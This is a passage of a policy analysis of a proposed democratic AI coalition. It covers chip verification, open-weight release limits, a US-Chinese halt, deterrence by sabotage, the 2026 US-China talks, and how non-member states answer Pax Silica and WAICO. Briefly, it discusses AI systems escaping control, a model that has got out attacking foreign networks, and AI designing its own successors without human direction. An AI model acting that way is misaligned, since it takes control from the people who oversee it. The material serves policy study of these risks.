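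In 2026 these were still pilots. Amodo was testing its method on a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing was running an H100 test site where a government-funded team tried to defeat the checks and published the failures as well. A frontier data centre has many thousands of chips, and its owner has a state's resources to hide things.

Inspectors can check only the chips they can find. Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site because they think remote checks are at too early a stage to rely on, since an owner could decline to update a chip's software. Intelligence agencies could look for large data centres through power use, supply records and informants. They would have much more trouble finding a stolen copy of a model or a new algorithm in a researcher's head.

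A settlement also needs each side to inspect the other. China would want to see inside American data centres, which hold the secrets that make up much of the lead. Amodei's answer for his own company is to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, but Beijing is unlikely to trust an American nonprofit's findings. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a United Nations General Assembly process on verification. That would give the checks wider legitimacy, but the process would probably outlast a lead of several months.

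### Models that anyone can download

Even a perfect settlement between governments might not end the acute risk period. It would reduce the temptation for states to gamble, but it would do little about a small group that wants to kill people and has downloaded a capable model. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability that appears in a coalition laboratory in January could be available in a downloadable model before the end of the year. Treaties on this scale usually take much longer than that to negotiate.

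The settlement would therefore need a rule on publishing weights, and China would have to enforce it on companies that reach foreign users mainly by releasing weights for free. American companies would have to follow it too. The rule might cover only models that fail agreed tests for biological or cyber risks, which would leave most open-weight models unaffected. Weights already published could not be recalled. Scher and colleagues point out that once merely running a model is dangerous, governments must control how models are run as well as how they are trained, which requires more intrusive measures.

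If such a model gets out first, the coalition has to fall back on defences such as repairing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines. The coalition's lead could help, since the strongest models would find many of the flaws first. But Scher and colleagues expect some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, to stay cheap and hard to stop. If they are right, a limit on releases has to come before the rest of the settlement.

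### A halt instead

Scher and colleagues propose skipping the race for a lead. Under their draft agreement of November 2025, a US-Chinese executive council would run a joint halt and use benefits or pressure to bring in other states. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the same limit Hausenloy and colleagues chose for their consortium, and require supervision of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster larger than sixteen H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

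A rough calculation shows why the cluster limit is so low. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so sixteen of them at half that speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations. But if better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, after ten years a single H100 could match that run in about five hours. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods, and uses interviews and whistleblower protections to detect breaches. The restrictions would last until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years, potentially decades.

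Under a halt, neither side gets a decisive lead, so neither has to trust the other with one, and a state that catches the other cheating can start training again. Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. They doubt that any realistic promise could sway a state that thinks its survival is at stake, but they argue that fear of war and of losing control of AI already gives both sides a reason to stop. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, similarly holds that a deal requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust.

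A halt would have serious drawbacks, many of which Scher and colleagues list. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. A state that left the agreement could also resume development quickly, because existing chips would remain. Amodei wants to slow development without halting it. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the danger, while Scher and colleagues think even five years might be too few. The choice between a coalition and a halt depends mostly on how much time one thinks alignment needs and how much worse one thinks the world would be if the Chinese government kept its present power.

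Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a halt does not exist. Public opinion may be less of an obstacle than governments are. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests starting with American rules, which it argues would slow China too, and extending them abroad later.

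Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States threaten to throttle trade if China refuses a mutual agreement. A coalition could do the same with chips, provided it was willing to stop pulling ahead once China agreed. It would also have to save that leverage for the purpose. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group describes Washington as choosing between trading away its technology controls in deals with Beijing and enforcing them, and expects a middle path. If Washington trades a control for something else, it can no longer offer that control in exchange for limits on AI.

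## How rival states would read and answer the coalition

The case for a coalition rests on the assumption that China will build advanced AI whatever the democracies do. This is certainly true in a weak sense, because Chinese companies already develop and sell AI on a large scale and would carry on. But the strategy depends on the stronger claim that China would race for superintelligence, at great cost and danger, even if nobody else did. Whether it would is partly determined by what its leaders think the coalition is for.

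### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. The standard account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), showed how two states that want only safety can still drift into an arms race or a war. Neither can read the other's intentions, so each arms against the worst case and treats the other's arms as a sign of hostility.

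Jervis thought the danger depended on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A border fortress, for example, reassures the neighbours because it cannot invade anyone. The two conditions give four situations:

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Most dangerous: even peaceful states arm heavily, and striking first may pay | States misread one another, but can usually be safe without much threat to others |
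| Preparations look different | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggressors have good prospects | Safest |

AI seems closest to the most dangerous of these. The same data centre can train a model to design medicines or to plan attacks, and a model that finds software flaws lets its owner either repair or exploit them. Nobody can count AI capability the way satellites count missiles. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and two co-authors add that hidden cyberattacks could leave one side weaker than it knows, so both might enter a war expecting to win. Whether AI favours attackers is less settled. Some analysts fear it could locate submarines and mobile missiles, while James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even superintelligence.

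A state that falls behind in an ordinary arms race can usually catch up later. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead might grow until the other side could never close it. A government that expects this cannot safely wait to see whether the leader is friendly.

Published plans for a coalition give China little reason to see it as friendly. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei's "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991" would give Chinese and Russian leaders clear grounds to fear for their security. If a coalition buried its data centres to protect them from attack, a rival could conclude that the coalition was preparing a bid for dominance and wanted nobody to be able to stop it. O'Keefe's regulatory club, which binds its own members' developers, should alarm China less than a secret joint laboratory, though its export controls would still hurt China.

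### What a rival could do

China could race harder. Chip denial limits how much it would gain, but a national project could pool the chips of Alibaba, Huawei and others, while American chips would still be split among companies.

Stealing a model would be easier for a rival than attacking the coalition. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney say China could very likely steal a model today if it wanted to. Keeping out the most capable intelligence services could take years of extreme effort. Chinese nationals also make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, so a project that excluded them to prevent theft would lose much of its talent. China would still lack the chips to run a stolen model on the American scale, but it could study the coalition's best work and narrow the gap.

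War is the least likely response but would be the worst. China could try a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, hoping that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which players who fell behind regularly attacked. Players in a game risk nothing, so this is weak evidence about governments. Despite their doubts about a preventive war, Rendall and his co-authors point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think the danger would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, more likely to end in war.

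China could also negotiate, or build a bloc of its own, and its proposed international AI organisation is a step towards one. A government can hold talks on AI safety while its intelligence service copies the other side's models, and a mixture of theft, talks and bloc-building would probably suit China better than any single course.

### Tegmark's suicide race

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark objects to the entente because he thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. If the West races to build it, he argues, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. Whichever side finishes first will then lose control of its system. He calls this a suicide race because everyone loses, unlike in an ordinary arms race, which one side can win.

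Supporters of the entente can dispute each step. They accept that AI could escape control, but expect to prevent it. One reader commented under Tegmark's essay that the real question is whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader guessed that Amodei put the chance of losing control at 5 to 25 per cent, and the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody intervened. With odds like these, a race could be the smaller danger. If Tegmark is right that loss of control is the default outcome, almost nothing would justify a race.

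Tegmark offers no evidence that Western racing would cause Chinese racing. He treats China as reacting almost entirely to the West, while supporters of the entente think its conduct is almost entirely independent of what the West does. If the supporters are right, abandoning the entente would not stop the race. The race would still create a danger of cutting corners on safety. Aschenbrenner replies that a "healthy" lead allows the leader to slow down when the work becomes dangerous. Rendall and his co-authors answer that this assumes a government that cares about safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration's talk of AI dominance. Aschenbrenner's argument also assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without trying to stop it.

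Tegmark's alternative is tool AI, which people can control and which helps them with specific goals. Governments would set binding safety standards, as they do for medicines and aircraft, and would allow every tool that met them. A developer of AGI would have to show quantitatively that its system was safe before releasing it, and perhaps before building it. He compares this to the rule for jet engines, whose makers must show a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent an hour. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, for their own protection, and then to press the rest of the world to follow.

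This plan is attractive because neither Washington nor Beijing has to trust the other at the start. China would regulate its developers for its own benefit, as it does when it tests medicines. But a government would have less incentive to follow the rule if it believed that breaking it would bring dominance, a far greater reward than any company gains by selling an untested drug. The standard would also be hard to apply. Engineers can measure how often engines fail by running a thousand of them, but nobody can safely test superintelligent systems that way to see how many escape.

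Deciding what counts as a tool has also become harder since Tegmark wrote in October 2024. Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads part of the company's research, and regulators would have to decide whether such a model is still a tool. A strict definition would take away products that companies already depend on.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is self-defeating, but they leave open how likely loss of control is. Besides the belief in a decisive military advantage, they assume that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

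A well-informed rival would see a project on the verge of that advantage as a threat to its existence. If the rival could steal the results, the race would gain the leader little. If it could not, it would have a reason to attack. They see three ways out of this, and reject them all:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and there would be no need to beat it.
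- The leader might keep the project secret, which is unlikely when the data centres and their power supplies are visible from space.
- The rival might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety work.

If the military assumption is true, the risk of losing control is also higher. A system can overtake every other military and every other AI system only if it improves very fast, which leaves researchers the least time to learn how to control it. Whoever commanded such a system could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones.

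A race could still happen if each side expected the other to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Washington regards a Chinese victory as no better than extinction, it will build, because it sees building as the smaller risk. The 20 per cent represents the coalition's assumption about China, and an agreement that lowered it below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

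They also put numbers on the trust dilemma described earlier. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back, and *W* the value of racing alone. Holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth *Wp* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when

*p* > 1 / (11 − *W*)

| Value of racing alone (*W*) | How sure a state must be that the other will hold back |
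|---|---|
| 2 (their figure) | 11 per cent |
| 5 | 17 per cent |
| 8 | 33 per cent |
| 9.5 | 67 per cent |
| 10 or more | No level of confidence is enough |

This is why they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. Their conclusion also depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which they set at 2 because they expect a lone winner to face war, a runaway system or the collapse of its own democracy. Someone who thinks a careful coalition would probably avoid these outcomes, and that a world led by democracies would be much better than today's, might put it above 10. The trust dilemma would then become a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, but that too depends on how governments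 rate the dangers of winning.

A coalition can reduce the risk of provoking its rivals by seeking a smaller lead. Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence but not the pursuit of a general technological advantage. If AI improves gradually, other states can keep up well enough to defend themselves, so they have less reason to attack. But a gradual lead is also less likely to make China accept the coalition's terms. A supply-chain club that keeps its members eight months ahead may be fairly safe for this reason, but it may also fail to produce a settlement.

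### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to answer a bid for dominance with sabotage. Three months earlier, Schmidt had helped write *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, which urged democracies to secure an advantage in frontier AI. An advantage is less than a monopoly, so the two papers do not directly contradict each other, but a rival that could not tell which of these the coalition wanted might respond as *Superintelligence Strategy* describes.

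Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument on how exposed AI projects are. A rival could begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, perhaps through an insider who corrupts training data or hackers who make the chips fail more often. It could then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply by cyber means, and finally fire missiles at it. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could cost several hundred billion dollars. They conclude that the leader should expect rivals to wreck any project that seems about to give it control over them, and so should not start one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell one another which projects they would attack, build data centres far from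 cities and allow inspections.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this would work the way nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and China might never find one that clearly justified an attack. It might also miss the decisive step, a problem that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) treats as the plan's main weakness. China's threat to attack may not be believable either, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders might prefer American dominance to nuclear retaliation. Washington could also resist by hardening its data centres and promising massive retaliation, which Wildeford and Delaney call risky, though not obviously riskier than relying on sabotage without clear rules.

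Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these critics apply the wrong test. Sabotage happens before the danger arrives, so it does not require a secure ability to strike back, and it can deter even when the victim cannot prove who did it. They propose one line that a state could recognise, the point at which a huge number of AI systems design their own successors without human direction. Some critics think this could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts allow months or years.

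Proponents of stopping rival AI projects by force compare their plan with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the United States has nuclear weapons with which to retaliate and Iran did not. It is still a useful warning to the coalition. China would not need to be sure of success to try covert sabotage, because Washington would have little basis to retaliate if a training run failed for no obvious reason. A joint project that put most of the coalition's frontier work in one place would also give saboteurs an easier target.

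Researchers at RAND have proposed less confrontational approaches. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller would make the American AI industry robust enough to survive attacks, so that attackers would gain little. This kind of resilience is probably better for stability than secrecy, since spreading data centres around does not hide what they do. But a rival that relied on sabotage to keep the coalition in check would still lose some of its protection against the coalition.

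### Would China compete anyway?

The usual reply to all three arguments is that China would compete whatever the coalition did, and would bargain seriously only with a stronger side. There is plenty of evidence of competition. Beijing was paying for a domestic chip industry before the American export controls began, and Chinese companies have smuggled chips and copied American models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step toward artificial superintelligence.

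By contrast, the Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mainly concerns the use of AI in industry, science and public services. It set a target of 70 per cent adoption for new AI devices and agents by 2027. Rendall and his co-authors see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was constructed almost entirely by people associated with the United States. Some of them stood to gain from it. An essay in the American law and security publication Lawfare quotes a technology lobbyist who cited the race with China to argue for a ten-year ban on AI regulation by American states. A government could still conceal a superintelligence project, but it would be odd to base one on companies that publish their best models' weights.

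History gives mixed support to the idea that strength gets a rival to negotiate. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The two countries signed their first treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, after the Soviet Union had built an arsenal of comparable size. The best evidence for the idea is the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out when NATO began to deploy its own missiles in Europe in 1983, but they came back in 1985 and agreed to remove theirs. NATO gave up its missiles in return, however, and a coalition that meant to keep its AI lead would offer China no such exchange.

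China also negotiated from strength in 2025, when its controls on rare earths helped bring American concessions. Those talks suggest that both governments bargain when each can hurt the other, a condition that fits the present better than the world the entente hopes to create.

### What Chinese officials and experts say

Chinese state media describe an American-led coalition as containment. Global Times' *Washington's AI split strategy is already dead on arrival* (2026) predicted in August 2026 that governments would hedge instead of taking sides, after Reuters reported that Washington would tell dozens of countries to choose between the American and Chinese AI frameworks. The article claimed that exclusion would speed up an independent Chinese technology system, as exclusion from the International Space Station had led China to build its own station. Global Times is a nationalist state newspaper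 and its English edition is for foreigners, so the prediction shows what Beijing wants other countries to believe. The article threatens no attack and presents a rival bloc as the answer to the coalition.

Chinese experts have been discussing loss of control for several years. In Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and other Chinese scientists joined Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio in calling for limits that no AI system should cross. One limit was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That September, a Chinese government standards committee published an AI safety framework that listed the possibility of AI trying to seize control from humans. Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models, which the Chinese developer Z.AI helped write, covers similar dangers.

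Tegmark's proposal and the Manhattan Trap both depend on Chinese leaders seeing superintelligence as a danger to China itself. Public warnings from experts, repeated by a government body, make that more plausible, but they do not show that the Politburo would give up a military advantage to avoid that danger. American scientists have issued similar warnings for years without stopping American companies.

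### The talks of 2026

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council called it an AI dialogue. The two texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise almost identical. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

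The agreement came amid many calls for regulation and while American models were ahead, so supporters of the coalition can say that pressure did not keep China away. But an exchange of views commits neither side to anything. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that, a week later, Trump turned down these calls and instead announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six American technology companies.

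Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would go well beyond the 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Voice of America noted in November 2026 that no written statement from the talks mentioned such an agreement.

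The incident channel may matter more than the statements. If an American model escaped and began attacking Chinese networks, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an act of war, and a call from Washington could convince it that the attack was an accident. The channel would only help if Beijing answered, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

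### Telling a defensive China from one set on dominance

Speeches are poor evidence of a government's intentions, because one that wanted dominance would make the same speeches. Suppose an observer thinks China is equally likely to be defensive or set on dominance. If a defensive China would call for human control of AI 95 per cent of the time and a China set on dominance would do so 90 per cent of the time, hearing the call raises the chance that China is defensive only from 50 to 51 per cent.

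The coalition could better test China's intentions with an offer that would set back an ambitious government much more than a cautious one. It might propose that both sides limit their largest training runs and admit inspectors. If, for illustration, a defensive China would accept 60 per cent of the time and one set on dominance 15 per cent, acceptance would raise the chance of a defensive China from 50 to 80 per cent, while a refusal would lower it to 32 per cent. The offer must be one that a frightened government could accept. If it froze China permanently in second place, both kinds of government would refuse, and the coalition would learn nothing.

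Some of China's conduct would indicate its aims even if the coalition made no offer. A single state project that gathered the country's chips and hid its staff would suggest that China sought dominance, especially if the project aimed to build AI that designs its own successors. So would a refusal to slow down after the coalition had verifiably done so. China would seem less intent on dominance if it spent mostly on adopting AI, legally limited Chinese companies' most dangerous models, or slowed its build-up when American controls eased.

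The coalition's own behaviour makes some of these signs harder to read. Chinese companies have begun to keep back their best models, which could mean that Beijing is preparing for a race, or only that they have copied American practice. A data centre might be hardened to protect a bid for dominance or to guard against sabotage. Chinese analysts have the same difficulty with the United States, where officials have spoken of both dominance and joint guardrails within a few months. To learn whether China would stop, someone has to offer to stop with it. A coalition that is several months ahead could make the first offer, a short, inspected pause, at less risk than China could.

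## How non-members see the coalition

Most of the world's governments are neither members of an AI coalition nor its rivals. They have no frontier developer, they buy AI from the United States or China, and many would like to go on buying from both. A coalition needs these states despite their small AI industries, because they have minerals, cheap electricity and customers, and because chips sold to them can end up being used by Chinese companies. Coalition plans rely on benefit sharing to bring them in, but these governments will also consider whether they could join the bloc as members or should keep their distance to avoid being dominated by it.

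### Power and threat

A hegemon is a state or bloc strong enough to set rules for other states and punish those that refuse to follow them. Other states do not always mind having one. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger thought the depression of the 1930s lasted so long partly because no leading power would keep its markets open and lend in a crisis. A club with open criteria publishes its entry conditions and admits any state that meets them. The European Union comes close. Since 1993 it has required applicants to have a stable democracy, a working market economy and the ability to take on its laws, although every existing member must still agree to each admission.

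The American political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance, meaning that they ally against a danger, according to how threatened they feel. This depends on a power's total strength, its nearness, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions appear. Many theorists had expected states to ally against whichever power was strongest, but Walt argued that this did not fit the Cold War, when most other industrial countries sided with the United States and its allies even though they were much richer than the Soviet bloc. In the Middle Eastern alliances he studied, states balanced far more often than they bandwagoned, which means siding with the power that threatens them. Weak states with no ally at hand were the most likely to bandwagon.

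A coalition that controls most of the world's AI chips will look strong whatever it does. Distance gives other countries little protection against a cyberattack, or against a provider that can switch off the model their tax office runs on. The coalition has more control over how its intentions look than over either of these. Between January 2025 and late 2026, American dominance in AI chips changed little, but the US government's terms for other countries changed a great deal. The reactions of those countries are therefore a rough test of Walt's idea that states respond to how threatening a power seems, not just to how strong it is.

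### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen governments, including those of Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy American AI chips almost without limit. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could expect to get none. Each of the others, well over a hundred, received an allowance equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027. At the price Scher and colleagues give, that is about $1.6 billion of chips, enough for a large national programme but far less than the biggest American companies were buying each year. A government could double its allowance by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, and companies could earn more by passing security checks.

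The administration wanted to stop smuggling through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States or with close allies. But only 12 of the other 31 NATO members were in the top tier. Poland was not, although it spent a larger share of its economy on defence than the United States did and was the main route for Western arms into Ukraine. In a speech at Harvard, *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, Kennedy (2025) put the number of excluded NATO allies at 22, though the list implies 19. The rule also split the European Union, since only ten of its 27 members were in the top tier. The European Commission objected at once. Goods move freely within the union, so a chip delivered to Germany could cross into Poland without a customs check.

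Kennedy, who directs a Washington institute on strategic competition, wanted clear ways for countries to earn access, and warned that "every country America excludes, China will include." The warning was premature for chips, because China did not have enough for its own companies, but fairer for models, which Chinese developers were already giving away.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. One of its stated reasons was that demoting dozens of countries to a second tier would harm diplomatic relations with them. Since the rule never took effect, nobody knows whether those countries would have turned towards China. The loudest complaints came from friendly governments that did not expect an American attack but resented their rank and feared for their industries. Walt's theory is about security, so it only partly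 explains their reaction.

### Pax Silica

Seven months later, in December 2025, the State Department took nearly the opposite approach when it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF, lists the seven founding signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, including the European Union, India, Argentina, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Kazakhstan.

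The *Pax Silica Declaration* is not binding. Its signatories intend to cooperate against dumping and overcapacity, to help one another enforce their own rules on sensitive technology, and to "endeavor" to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. It sets no conditions for entry, has no democracy test or ban on joining other groups, and does not define a trusted partner. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the initiative a reversal from the Diffusion Rule, because it promises access and had no licensing requirements attached. But a state that Washington turned away could not show that it had met a published condition, and in that respect Pax Silica is less like an open club than the European Union is.

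The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 economies signed in June 2026 alongside the second Pax Silica summit, favours "pro-growth" regulation and joint exports of AI technology, and contains no rules on dangerous models. Pax Silica offers outsiders mainly business opportunities, whereas O'Keefe's regulatory club would offer them a part in making the world safer.

Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, supports the initiative but finds few tangible results so far, chiefly a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project in Panama to track cargo. He reports that critics call it unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent about membership, since Canada and Mexico have not signed. He describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which each country signs the common declaration and then makes its own agreements with Washington. Bean calls this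 flexible, but it means smaller states bargain with the United States one at a time. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* notes that Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China the same week as the founding summit. Governments that had just joined a project to counter China's dominance could reasonably wonder what the Americans wanted from it.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, argues in *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) that a country which builds on American chips, cloud services and models takes on switching costs that last for decades. He considers this a strength because it holds together partners as unfriendly to each other as Israel and Qatar. A government still deciding whether to join would probably see it as a risk. Fedasiuk himself warns of a backlash if Washington treats its partners as vassals.

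The Philippines has already had a dispute of this kind. Pax Silica plans a 4,000-acre industrial zone there, and in May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site said the Americans had asked for the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff. Manila refused. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. Singapore could complain of something different. It was a founding signatory, yet BIS's November 2026 rule still treats it as a possible route for chips into China, a suspicion the Diffusion Rule had already made official.

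### The demand to choose

In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The 29 signatories in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) include China itself, though some accounts describe the founders as Russia and 28 others. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia and Brazil among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. WAICO's broad stated aims are to promote cooperation on AI and to make it beneficial, safe and fair. At a conference, Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental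 AI cooperation organization* (2026).

A month later, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 economies that had signed the June statement, as reported in AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote. They described the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment incompatible with membership in initiatives that had conflicting expectations. The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways." Reuters could not find out when the department planned to send the letter or whether it would revise it first.

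The declaration contains no such obligation, so Washington would have been adding one after countries had signed. An open club can change its rules, but its members normally have a say.

Demanding that countries choose between the United States and China helps the coalition with some countries and hurts it with others. Suppose cooperation with the United States is worth 10 to a country and cooperation with China is worth 6. Without the demand, the country cooperates with both and gets 16. If it has to choose, it stays with the United States and loses 6 because of an American decision. A country that values the two at 5 and 6 chooses China. The coalition gains only what the first country had been giving China, such as minerals or a market, and loses the second country altogether. That could be worthwhile if the minerals are scarce enough, and Reuters describes the aim as starving China of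 resources.

Kazakhstan was the one country known to have joined both groups. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in June, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, sat beside Xi in Shanghai three weeks later. RUSI, a British defence think tank, traces the sources of the country's technology in *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the country had to wait for an American export licence before launching the first. Its two main Kazakh-language models use weights that Meta published. The government plans a data centre complex with 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips, at least twice the national allowance under the Diffusion Rule. China supplies other parts of the country's technology. Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

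The political scientist Randall Schweller argued against Walt in 1994 that states often align for profit more than for safety. Kazakhstan fits his account better than Walt's. It borders China, sells minerals that both sides want, and has used its position to deal with each. Global Times had a propaganda purpose, but it fairly described the dilemma for such countries when it said that giving up China would hurt their manufacturing and giving up the United States would cut them off from the most advanced computing power.

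### What followed

If Washington sent the letter, it did not enforce it. RUSI reported on 22 October that Kazakhstan was still the only country in both groups. On 4 October, Kazakhstan, the United States and 15 other countries had endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes this American-led declaration, in which governments promised researchers more access to AI tools, data and computing, experiments with new ways of funding science, and more support for young scientists. Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO, also endorsed it, and the IANS report mentions no condition about other memberships. Washington can cooperate with these countries on science policy without giving up chips, and the State Department could still apply the exclusive rule to investment and supply-chain projects.

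WAICO had grown from 29 members to 38 by 19 August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is weak evidence that American pressure drove states towards China, because the draft letter had become public only a few days earlier. China's legislature ratified the founding agreement on 6 November, and *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China was the first of the 38 to do so. The organisation was not yet fully operational. Joining has so far required very little of governments, so membership is a poor measure of whether states are balancing against the United States in Walt's sense.

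Singapore may be more informative, because it has close ties with both powers and much to lose. In September its government told parliament that it had received an invitation to WAICO and would consider it alongside its other engagements. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) records that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no position on either body. In November the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said ASEAN must stay open to all major powers, according to CNA's *ASEAN unity, deeper integration key measures of successful 2027 chairmanship* (2026). Singapore is a founding signatory of Pax Silica, but it was not treating its signature as a choice of side.

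### Verification and legitimacy

The fullest criticism of a closed coalition is a June 2026 essay for the Toda Peace Institute by Jordan Ryan, a former UN official. The essay responds to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Ryan welcomes Amodei's proposals for regulation at home but objects that the institution would be limited to allies even though the risks cross borders. For example, a pathogen designed with an AI model would threaten people whatever alliance their government belonged to.

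Ryan thinks any system for managing these risks needs verification and legitimacy, and that both are hard for a coalition to get. Inspectors need access to the places where the danger is, and the coalition may not trust those places. Governments are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Ryan observes that developing countries appear only once in Amodei's essay, as recipients of benefits, though weak health systems and poor cyberdefences leave many of them badly exposed. His model is the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which served rivals as well as friends.

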